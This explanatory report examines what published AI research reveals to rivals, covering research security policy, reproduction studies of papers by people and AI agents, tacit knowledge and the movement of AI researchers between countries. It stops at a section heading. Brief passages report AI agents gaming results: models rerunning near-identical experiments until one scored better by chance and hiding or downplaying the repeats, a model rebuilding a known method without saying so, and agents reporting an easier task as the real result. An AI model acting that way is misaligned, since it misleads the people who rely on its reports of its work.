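# What can leak from open AI research when results are published

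## Research security and the parts of an AI project

Research security means protecting research from misappropriation and from hidden interference by foreign governments. In the United States, the term applies to government-supported research, much of it at universities. NSF's *Definitions* (2023), the US National Science Foundation's glossary for federal research funding, covers misappropriation that works "to the detriment of national or economic security". The concern is what another state could do with a stolen result, more than the scientist's own loss.

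Research security is awkward to apply to AI because researchers put most AI papers online, and many also post the finished models, so rivals can download them. Security measures can protect only what researchers leave out of publication or have not released yet, and how much that is varies a lot between parts of a project.

Current US policy dates from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which the first Trump administration issued in its last week, in January 2021. The National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (2022) identified two concerns: foreign governments inducing American scientists to run research for them in secret, and scientists improperly passing on nonpublic results from federally funded work. NSF likewise treats unauthorised transfer of nonpublic information as one mark of the foreign recruitment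 schemes it calls malign. Scholarly talks and publications on uncontrolled subjects are exempt, unless an institution or programme on a government list backs them.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) complains that some foreign governments exploit open research environments to avoid the cost of doing the research themselves. Its measures include a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, automated vetting of grant proposals, monitoring of funded projects and cybersecurity guidelines for researchers. None of these stops a foreign government from saving money by studying published American papers, which is roughly what the strategy complains about.

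### Security and integrity

Research integrity means doing research with honest methods that others can verify, reporting results accurately, and keeping to the norms of the profession. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, traces how the idea developed in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), a report written for NSF. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences defined misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and federal policy adopted much the same definition in 2000. A 2017 Academy report set out six values that underlie research integrity: objectivity, honesty, openness, accountability, fairness and stewardship.

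A project can have either research security or research integrity without the other. A fabricated dataset can be stored on a well-guarded server, and an impeccable experiment can leak. The two can also conflict, because openness is one of the listed elements of integrity and a laboratory that withholds its work for security reasons is less open.

Research security and research integrity overlap when a researcher hides an obligation. In one of JASON's cases, a professor runs a federally funded laboratory at home and a related one abroad, funded by the other country, without telling the home university. Results from one laboratory go to the other to sustain its funding, with no benefit to the laboratory that produced them. JASON wanted NSF and universities to treat such failures to disclose as presumptive violations of research integrity, with consequences like those for scientific misconduct.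 This approach is attractive because universities already have procedures for handling misconduct, and it doesn't require closing off a field of science.

Disclosure rules work on people who have something to declare, but they do little about a postdoc who talks too freely over dinner or an outsider who has broken into the group's server. JASON also conceded that the scale and scope of the problem were poorly defined, so nobody could tell how much of it disclosure would reveal.

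### How developers make a model

The three main inputs to modern AI are computing power (usually called "compute"), data and algorithms. A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next fragment of a text, then adjust the weights slightly to make its predictions more accurate. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text.

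In post-training, the next stage, developers train the pretrained model further on worked examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions or solves harder tasks. The result is a file of numbers. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without seeing the training data or code. The training recipe is the full set of choices behind the model: the design of the network, the mixture of data, the settings and the order of the stages.

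Academic research contributes most directly to algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses "algorithmic insights" to mean techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain each year in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms.

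Their appendix of examples includes the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), the Adam optimiser, mixture-of-experts routing and reinforcement learning from human feedback, all with references to papers that anyone can read. The list is biased towards published ideas, because nobody can list the insights that companies have kept secret. Still, laboratories published many of the ideas that made current AI possible.

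### One project and its assets

Suppose a university group finds a change to the training procedure that lets a model reach the same performance with 20 percent less compute, and will publish it in a few months. The saving is equivalent to having 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much compute. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given performance has halved every eight months, and at that pace the field gains as much in about two and a half months. The discovery is useful but far from revolutionary, so it is a fair example of a lot of academic AI work.

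The group owns more than a discovery, though.

| Asset | What it is here | Public after publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The change itself and the reason it works | Yes |
| Paper | The text, the main results, an appendix of settings | Yes |
| Know-how | Knowing when the change fails and how to spot a bad run early | Only what someone writes down |
| Code | A tidy training script, and the messy codebase behind it | The script, yes; the codebase, no |
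| Data | A public text collection, which the group has filtered | The collection already is; the filtered version, no |
| Training recipe | Every choice behind the final model | In part |
| Weights | The final model, plus many intermediate and failed versions | The final model, yes; the others, no |
| Compute account | Logins and hours on a university cluster and a cloud service | No |
| Unpublished results | Variants that failed, and a half-finished follow-up | Some of them, in later papers |

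Before the paper appears, everything in the table except the public text collection is private. The group keeps the items marked "yes" secret only until a date it has chosen. The compute account differs from the other items because it isn't information. An intruder who gains access to it can use the machines, but learns about the project only if the files are stored in the same place.

### Three ways out

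Deliberate disclosure includes papers, conference talks and code releases, as well as a draft that a group member sends to a friend with the supervisor's approval. Leakage occurs when such material gets out without permission, because someone steals it, breaks a rule or says too much. Inference occurs when an outsider works out unpublished details using only public information, for example by guessing part of a model's design from its benchmark scores and response speed.

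Leakage is disclosure without permission, and academic groups are often vague about what they permit. JASON heard many anecdotes of foreign scholars passing on sensitive information, and some of its own members had seen it happen in their groups. Usually nobody could establish what rules those groups had. Some cases that intelligence and law enforcement officials took for theft looked to JASON like ordinary collegial sharing between professors and the former postdocs they were helping to set up on their own. If the group in the example has never discussed whether the 20 percent figure is confidential, a student who mentions it to a former supervisor has let it out without clearly doing anything wrong.

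Leaks can happen at almost any stage of an AI project. Rockwell Clancy, a research scientist at Virginia Tech, lists data collection, joint model development with foreign partners, evaluation, publication and routine conversation about a project's progress as possible sources, but gives no count of incidents. Clancy's team has $300,000 from NSF to interview AI researchers about threats they have witnessed and turn their answers into fictional training scenarios.

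Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes of attack on algorithmic insights. The 20 experts they consulted rated the human routes, such as recruiting an insider or drawing someone out in conversation, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. These ratings are judgments, and the report focuses on leading AI companies. They don't apply directly to a university group, which has less money to spend on security and fewer secrets worth stealing. The finding that secrets can leak through people as well as computers probably still applies.

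### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Some of what the group knows is explicit, which means a stranger can learn it from words, formulas, tables or code alone. The rest is tacit. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which is usually summarized by his remark in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell".

A more practical definition for research security comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. His *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) counts as tacit whatever scientists can pass to one another through personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulas, diagrams or instructions. The title refers to a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after being set vibrating. A Moscow team had reported extraordinarily high values for about 20 years, but no Western laboratory could get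 near them until a Glasgow group succeeded in the summer of 1999, after a week in Moscow and two working visits from a Moscow scientist.

Collins separates five kinds of knowledge that travel this way, and most have an obvious counterpart in AI. First, a group may conceal a trick, or leave it out because the journal has no room. Second, it may not mention a setting because it doesn't realise that outsiders would choose differently. Third, some things are easier to point at than to describe, such as the look of a training curve that is about to go wrong. Fourth, some habits matter even though no one has noticed that they do. Fifth, people have abilities, such as speaking their native language, that they use without knowing how. These abilities play no major part in the sapphire story.

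In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins later regrouped all this into three types. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a social group and its shared judgment. Relational knowledge is tacit because someone is keeping it secret or because it hasn't occurred to anyone to explain it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to the book's reviewers, Collins described this type as tacit "for no deep reason". People can make it explicit, at least a bit at a time.

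AI research involves little manual work and its instruments are text, so a large share of its tacit knowledge is probably relational. If so, the know-how listed in the table is less secure than it looks. Much of it stays inside the group because nobody has written it down, and one thorough appendix or one talkative former student could change that. Packaging a method also makes know-how less of a barrier. Collins notes that difficult procedures become routine once somebody builds a ready-to-use version. If the group's change becomes an option in a standard software library, users will need very little of the know-how behind it.

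### What makes an insight hard to keep

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties affect how hard an algorithmic insight is to protect. The first is size. A new prompt format can be explained aloud in a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, meaning how many people need the insight for their work. A technique that engineers and IT staff must all apply has more possible leakers than one known only to a small research team. The third is medium, or where the insight is stored. A training recipe can exist in code, internal documents and its developers' memories at once, and each can be stolen in a different way. The fourth is observability, or how much an outsider can tell from the finished system. Competitors could easily notice the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem at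 length before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

An insight's value to someone else also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models and tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, would have improved almost any language model. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable before something better replaces it or another laboratory finds it independently, which takes a matter of weeks for some innovations.

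Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong relation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it contains, so even the most valuable insights may be easy to steal. Participants in their workshop thought that the central mechanism of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

The university group's discovery is weak on most of the protective properties. It is a few lines long and is recorded in code, slides and chat messages. The authors know it, and so does anyone who can open the shared code folder or who attended the lab meeting where it was discussed. Only observability is in its favour, since outsiders have nothing to observe until the group releases something. Even the group doesn't know whether the change transfers, because it has tried it only on small models. The discovery can stay secret only for the months left before the paper is published.

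The value of stolen AI research depends on who steals it. Anyone with the right hardware can use stolen weights immediately. A thief needs compute, data and engineers to use a stolen insight, but it can then improve every model they train. An insight that cuts training costs by 20 percent is almost worthless to a rival without a computing cluster, unless the rival can sell it. To a company about to spend $100 million on training, it could be worth $20 million if it still works at that scale.

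## What readers can rebuild from a published paper

Once the university group publishes, anyone can read about the change that cuts training compute by 20 percent, but a rival can't benefit from it until someone turns the text back into a working program. How often people and AI systems manage this is a reasonable gauge of how much a paper reveals.

### How reproduction works

Reproduction means rebuilding a paper's method to obtain its results again. An engineer at another laboratory would start by reading the group's paper to work out what the change does and when in training it applies. The engineer then has to make the choices the paper leaves open. For example, the paper might give the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, but not how the group lowered that rate towards the end of training. The engineer then writes the code, trains a model and compares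 the outcome with the published one. If the rebuilt version saves 6 percent instead of 20, the engineer looks for the cause, makes a change and tries again.

When an engineer's rebuilt version falls short of the published result, the engineer may have made a mistake or guessed a setting wrongly, or the paper may be incomplete. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, point out that page limits lead authors to leave details in the code and out of the paper, and that the code quite often differs from the paper's description. Some authors also raise their scores with tricks they barely mention, such as combining the outputs of several models. Someone who follows such a paper faithfully will get a lower score and may never find out why.

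The comparison can also go wrong if an engineer or an AI system under time pressure switches to an easier version of the task, gets a good number and reports it as the paper's result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, recommends committing to the data, the measure and the threshold for success before the run. Checking the code afterwards doesn't reveal the switch, because the easier run is genuine and the code works.

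A rival company can benefit from a published change without fully reproducing the paper's results. It only wants to save compute on its own models, whereas a scientist wants to know whether the published claims hold. If an attempt saves 12 percent but falls short of the published result, it has failed as a reproduction but is still useful to the company.

### One researcher and 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the first systematic count of how often reproduction succeeds. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff had tried to implement 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. A paper passed if his own code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. He allowed some slack on very large improvements, so a 300-fold speedup could confirm a claimed 700-fold one. Of the 255 papers, 162 passed, or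 63.5 percent.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper. Readability best predicted whether he could reproduce a paper. He measured it by how many readings he needed before he had a full implementation, and he reproduced every paper that took only one. He was also more likely to reproduce papers that listed their settings. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference, so a group that withholds its code can still reveal its method by describing it clearly.

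Raff emailed authors with questions about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. He also reproduced 139 of the 205 papers whose authors he never contacted, or 68 percent, so the 50 were probably harder than average. The higher success rate when authors replied doesn't prove that their answers made the difference, because authors who reply to strangers may also write better papers, and Raff thought that a reply might have motivated him to keep going.

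His overall success rate probably overstates how reproducible the average paper is. He was building a software library and chose many well-known algorithms that lecture notes and other sources already explained. He was also a single reader with particular interests, and he failed with every paper he tried on Bayesian methods or fairness. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off. At the historical pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given performance falls about a hundredfold in that time, so a rival that slow would have gained nothing from the paper.

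### AI agents as readers

AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own, can now attempt every step of a reproduction. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, asked agents to rebuild from scratch the experiments in 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents could browse the internet but not look at the authors' code. They had up to 12 hours per paper and a single GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training. They also received clarifications written for the test by the papers' authors, which an ordinary reader wouldn't have.

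The researchers worked with an author of each paper to break its reproduction down into small requirements, 8,316 in all. Some cover whether the right code exists, and others whether it runs and whether its results match the paper. Another language model marks each requirement as met or not, and the score is the weighted share the agent met. An agent can therefore score 21 percent without fully reproducing any of the papers.

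The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. The researchers also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 percent for OpenAI's o1 model. The model led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. Even the original authors' code wouldn't score 100 percent, because it is often incomplete or has bugs.

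These scores date from early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. The gains are clearest when the agent has the authors' code and only needs to get it running. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests this, rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025. The test's maintainers then declared it solved.

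Rebuilding a whole study is still much harder. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent set-ups on 93 tasks from 12 areas of research. The best set-up earned 59.08 percent in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98 percent). On 71 tasks no set-up succeeded completely. The agents often built and ran a plausible model but did worst at checking whether the result was right. The tasks cover fields well beyond AI, so the 59 percent isn't a newer score on OpenAI's test.

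In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), where each agent had one GPU for an hour, every agent did worse on more recent papers, and papers on language models were among the hardest to replicate. Those are the papers a rival would most want to rebuild. Newer methods may be more complicated, but the agents may also have learned the older ones from their training data, in which case they weren't working from the paper alone.

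### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Papers leave out many of the details readers need to rebuild the work. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 8,921 PaperBench requirements from 23 papers against each paper's text. The text fully specified 45.4 percent of all the requirements and 37.3 percent of those about writing code. Missing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training starts, accounted for about a quarter of the gaps.

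Readers can also recover much of the other 54.6 percent, because a competent engineer fills many gaps with standard choices and a lot of the rest is in other people's code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built PaperRepro to recover such details automatically. They count a choice as tacit knowledge if an agent can't settle it from the paper alone but can with the help of related papers' code, test runs and the wider practice of the field.

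This gives them three kinds of missing knowledge, in order of difficulty:

- **Relational knowledge** becomes clear from the code of the papers that the target paper cites. The authors may have reused a component from an earlier system and assumed that readers would know it.
- **Somatic knowledge** becomes clear only when the agent runs the program and sees what happens. A training log may reveal, for example, that a calculation is unstable.
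- **Collective knowledge** becomes clear only from comparing many projects. It includes habits that a whole field shares, such as a usual way of preparing the data.

The names come from Collins, but their meanings have changed. PaperRepro has no body, so "somatic" knowledge here doesn't mean bodily skill, and the system can learn a deliberate secret only if it appears in other people's code or becomes apparent in a test run. The definition excludes choices that none of these resources can settle. The study therefore measures how well a machine recovers the knowledge that these resources make available, and doesn't measure how much a research group could keep secret.

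PaperRepro first ranks the cited papers that have public code by relevance. It sorts the components of the new method into those it can copy, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch, and assembles a first version. It then runs this version, reads the error messages, compares the scores with those in the paper and makes repairs. Finally, it draws on a store of common practices that it compiled earlier by reproducing papers from a training set of 191. In two of the three fields tested, more than 70 percent of the first version came from other groups' code. Readers can therefore rebuild more of a paper when other groups in its field publish their code, even if its own authors publish none.

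The researchers tested the system on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning (which deals with data about networks). They measured the gap between the official program and the rebuilt one:

gap = |official score − rebuilt score| ÷ the larger of the two × 100%

If the official program scores 0.80 and the rebuilt one 0.72, the difference is 0.08 and the gap is 10 percent. A rebuilt program that doesn't run scores zero, so the gap is 100 percent. One that beats the original also has a gap, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference.

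PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 percent, against 34.72 percent for the next best system, which used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro's average ranged from 3.27 percent on long-term forecasting to 25.44 percent on detecting anomalies in time series. Experts rated its code 8.49 out of 10 for fidelity to the method, matching settings and completeness.

Whether a score within 10 percent of the original is close enough depends on how much the original method improved on earlier work. Suppose the previous best method scored 0.78. The official program's 0.80 would be an improvement, but the rebuilt program's 0.72, though 90 percent of the official score, would be worse than the previous best.

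The researchers also switched off parts of the system one at a time. The gap on recommendation systems rose from 10.77 to 49.55 percent without the cycle of test runs and repairs, to 36.88 percent without the store of common practices, and to only 21.77 percent without the detailed analysis of cited code. The order was the same for time series. A reader evidently learns a great deal by running a flawed version and fixing it, and can use the scores in the paper to tell when the program is still wrong. That kind of knowledge is hard to withhold from someone who has a computer and time to experiment.

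### The value of a published idea

PaperRepro always had the paper, so its results don't show how far a rival would have got without it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examines whether AI models could match a recent human invention they had never seen.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for post-training language models. In the usual approach, a model attempts a problem and learns from a single score for the whole attempt. In SDPO, the model also receives feedback, such as an error message, and re-evaluates its attempt using that feedback. Training then strengthens or weakens each small piece of the answer, depending on whether the feedback raised or lowered the probability the model assigns to it.

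Owen and Bye gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much its technique slowed training, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one run scored better by chance, and they hid or played down the repeats in their write-ups.

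The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in the study by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. The other, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

In this case, the idea was worth more than 3,000 GPU-hours of searching by a strong model, and readers could get it from the paper. Getting the full benefit also took skill in carrying it out, which the paper didn't supply. Epoch AI's experiment covered a single invention and a handful of models, so the 15 percent shouldn't be taken as a general rate. It also left out the competitor that matters most to a research group, another team of people who have read the same earlier papers. Such a team might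 find the idea within months, but the experiment doesn't show how likely that is.

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a dilemma for companies that publish a paper but withhold the code. If the paper contains enough to rebuild the method, withholding the code gains the company only a little time over its competitors, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. The evidence from agents suggests that many papers fall in between, with readers getting part of the benefit quickly and needing more work for the rest. The time gained also depends on the reader, since a laboratory with experienced engineers may need a week to rebuild a method that a less experienced one can't rebuild at all.

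### What papers omit about failure

A paper usually leaves out the experiments that failed and the explanations the researchers gave up, so their route from problem to solution looks more direct than it was. Liu and colleagues call this loss the "storytelling tax". The university group's paper omits every variant of the change that saved no compute or ruined the model. A rival who reads only the paper may spend weeks trying the same variants.

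Liu and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of repeated failure using 24,008 runs by AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Failed runs accounted for 90.2 percent of the total cost. A rival who stole a record of failures would save far less than that, because agents also fail when they write bad code or run out of time, and knowing that one approach fails doesn't stop them from trying another that fails too.

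Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test by packaging research into files that combined a project's reasoning, code, settings and results with a record of what hadn't worked. Agents using these packages succeeded at 64.4 percent of reproduction work, compared with 57.4 percent for agents using the ordinary paper and code. This modest gain can't be attributed entirely to the failure records, because the packages also spelled out settings that the papers had omitted.

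Failure records had a more direct effect in five tasks where agents had to improve on earlier work. They sped up progress, but they could also keep a capable agent from looking beyond what the previous team had tried. A rival who steals the university group's notes might save weeks of work but also miss the same ideas the group missed. The notes could be most useful to someone who, like Fable 5.1, has the right idea and a few bad results and needs to know whether to continue.

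### Small experiments and large training runs

Most of these tests are tiny by AI industry standards. The programs that agents wrote for PaperBench ran for an average of 5.5 minutes on a single GPU. PaperRepro covers subjects such as recommendation systems, which are very different from training a leading language model. Success on such papers is poor evidence that a reader could rebuild a company's largest model from its technical report.

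The little evidence from larger projects supports this doubt. Raff had access to computing clusters but never reproduced a paper that needed one. He suspected that such papers left out details of how the machines worked together, or that the available software wasn't good enough, but he couldn't tell which. His attempts ended in 2017, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

OpenRSI, an open research project, has previewed larger tests in which AI agents would use up to 20,864 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips per run. At an assumed $2 an hour, the largest run would cost about $42,000, and a company that spends $100 million on training spends roughly 2,400 times that. The tasks also give agents a human team's recipe to improve, so even good scores wouldn't show that agents can rebuild a large training run from a paper.

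The objection is weaker for academic research, where small experiments are common. A capable reader could probably rebuild the university group's experiments from a clear paper. The reader would then have to test whether the 20 percent saving holds for a large model, and a rival with a big computing cluster could do that before the group does.

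## Know-how that moves with people

A competent reader can reproduce many small AI experiments from a paper. Large training runs are harder to reproduce, probably in part because they take skills that people mostly learn from someone who already has them.

People who work side by side pass on things that writing leaves out, because neither person has to know beforehand what matters. Someone writing an appendix has to guess which details a stranger will get wrong, and a reader can't ask about a detail they don't know exists, but a colleague at the next desk sees the mistake. Suppose a new student joins the university group with the cheaper training method and wants to stop a run because the loss, a measure of the model's errors, has jumped. Someone who has run the method fifty times can tell the student that this always happens and that the jump goes away within an hour, which probably nobody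 would think to put in the paper.

### Building a laser from papers

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build a new gas laser, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in early 1970. The laser was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

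In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of the five North American laboratories that had helped them. Several had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way, even with access to unpublished reports. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a group with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins mapped 12 of these links, four of which involved someone moving for a long stay.

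He later gave Physics Today an example of what the papers left out. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show distances, so someone working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a long lead up to the top electrode. The long lead had too much inductance (it resisted sudden changes in current), so the laser didn't work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

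The experts didn't always know what mattered either. One laboratory gave other groups equations for the shape of the electrodes, and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one of those groups couldn't manage. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Two people also told Collins that they had failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser.

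Scientists withheld some of this knowledge on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always proved the work had been done but never enabled anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One described this as telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The most helpful British laboratory was a government defence establishment, apparently because it was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them.

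Secrecy about documents may therefore still matter, despite the laser case. The early papers were incomplete, partly on purpose, so the failures to build from them don't show what a reader could have done with complete ones. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but one American group that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins also acknowledged that he had chosen a case that suited his argument, because the experimental technique was new and nobody had learned it as a student. He didn't claim that building the laser from papers was impossible.

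Secrecy also worked rather well while it lasted. The Canadians had gone ahead despite assurances that the principle couldn't work, and classification kept their success from most British scientists for two years. Those scientists then learned from a short note in *New Scientist* that the principle worked. The note contained little they could build from, and their lack of know-how held them up for some months more, until they found someone to visit.

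### Designing nuclear weapons

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about a much larger technology in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge, which is close to Collins's. If weapons design depends on such knowledge, a country could keep every blueprint and still lose some of its ability to design weapons once its experienced designers retire.

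The two sociologists wrote in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

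This is good evidence that knowing the physics wasn't enough, but weaker evidence that stolen documents would be of little use, since engineers can write down much of what they learn by trial and error. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Soviet scientists still needed years of work, but they had reason to believe the design would succeed. In the 1960s the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Experts thought the result credible, although nobody built it.

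Weapons programmes can also be slow for reasons other than missing know-how. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins by listing other things a country needs, including fissile material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Computing clusters are a rough equivalent in AI.

### The skills at issue in AI

At least three skills in AI research resemble the laser builders' know-how. One is judging which experiments will scale. The university group can't yet tell whether its 20 percent saving will hold for a large model. People who have seen many ideas succeed or fail at larger scale can guess better.

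Another skill is diagnosing a failing training run. When the loss rises and stays high, the cause could be a bad batch of data, a learning rate that is too high, a rounding problem or a faulty chip, and these can look similar on a graph. Someone has to decide whether to wait, return to a saved copy of the model or abandon the run. The third skill is debugging large clusters. Thousands of chips have to stay synchronized, so one slow machine can delay them all. A damaged machine may also return wrong numbers without any error message.

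This know-how is probably easier to acquire than the laser builders' was, because AI researchers work mainly with software. A copied program includes the equivalent of the short lead even if its author didn't know it mattered. One British group in Collins's story built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser and couldn't get it to work. But an exact copy of a training script, run on the same kind of machine with the same software versions, will usually behave much like the original.

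AI researchers also get feedback faster. The more complicated TEA laser could take weeks to build, whereas an AI researcher can test a dozen settings on a small model overnight. Agents now do part of this work. PaperRepro, for example, recovered missing choices from related code and test runs.

All three advantages shrink as training runs get bigger. A fault that appears only when thousands of chips run together won't show up in a test on one chip, and a $100 million training run is too expensive to repeat a dozen times. Agents also still lack some of the judgment of experienced researchers. In Epoch AI's experiment, Fable 5.1 got a few bad results and abandoned a method that works, when an experienced colleague might have told it to keep going.

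People who have trained very large models probably have the know-how that is hardest to get without help, and most of them work at companies. A student who leaves a university group takes along useful habits and a good sense of how one method behaves, but not the skill of running a big cluster unless they have also worked on one.

### Who stays in the United States

*U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), from the National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), gives the latest official stay rates. Of the Chinese citizens on temporary visas who earned American science and engineering doctorates between mid-2016 and mid-2019, 83 percent were living in the United States in February 2023. Among temporary visa holders of all nationalities with doctorates in computer and mathematical sciences, the figure was 75 percent. The corresponding figures in the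 previous edition, which covered graduates of 2015–17, were 88 and 79 percent. The apparent decline is hard to interpret because the two groups of graduates overlap and the centre has since changed how it classifies fields.

Figures for AI alone are older. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 91 percent of Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later, but its data ran only to 2018. The five-year rate for the class of 2024 will not be available until 2029, so for now there is only data on their first jobs. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that among computer science doctorate recipients on temporary visas who had definite commitments, 89.9 percent had them in the United States. This figure leaves out graduates who had nothing settled yet.

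Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 named researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities who were at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

The ten included Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Yang finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years, and Apple wanted to hire him. He went home because he thought he would regret never having tried to start a company, so a more generous visa wouldn't have changed his decision.

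### Who never came

The results differ when researchers count everyone in the field instead of only people already in America. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, looked at authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports the main result, that the share working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent.

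*China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the share of elite AI researchers with a first degree from China rose from 46 to 57 percent. The share of that group working in China also rose, from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent now, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Multiplying these shares gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Researchers who took a first degree in China and now work there made up about 26 percent of the group in 2022 (0.46 × 0.57) and 39 percent in 2025 (0.57 × 0.69). If the share of Chinese-educated researchers working in China had stayed at 57 percent, the 2025 figure would have been about 32 percent. So around half of the increase came from China educating a larger share of the field's top researchers.

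The Carnegie figures cover only the 10,280 of 25,677 authors whose full career histories Ma and Yang could trace. They may also undercount people at American companies that publish little of their best work, and those people are likely to have much of the know-how about large training runs.

Few researchers move in the other direction. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China has tried to attract more by introducing a visa for scientists and offering large grants. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that international science and engineering enrolment at American universities fell 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, but this was mainly due to a drop in master's students from India, so it is little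 evidence of a change in Chinese AI doctorates.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

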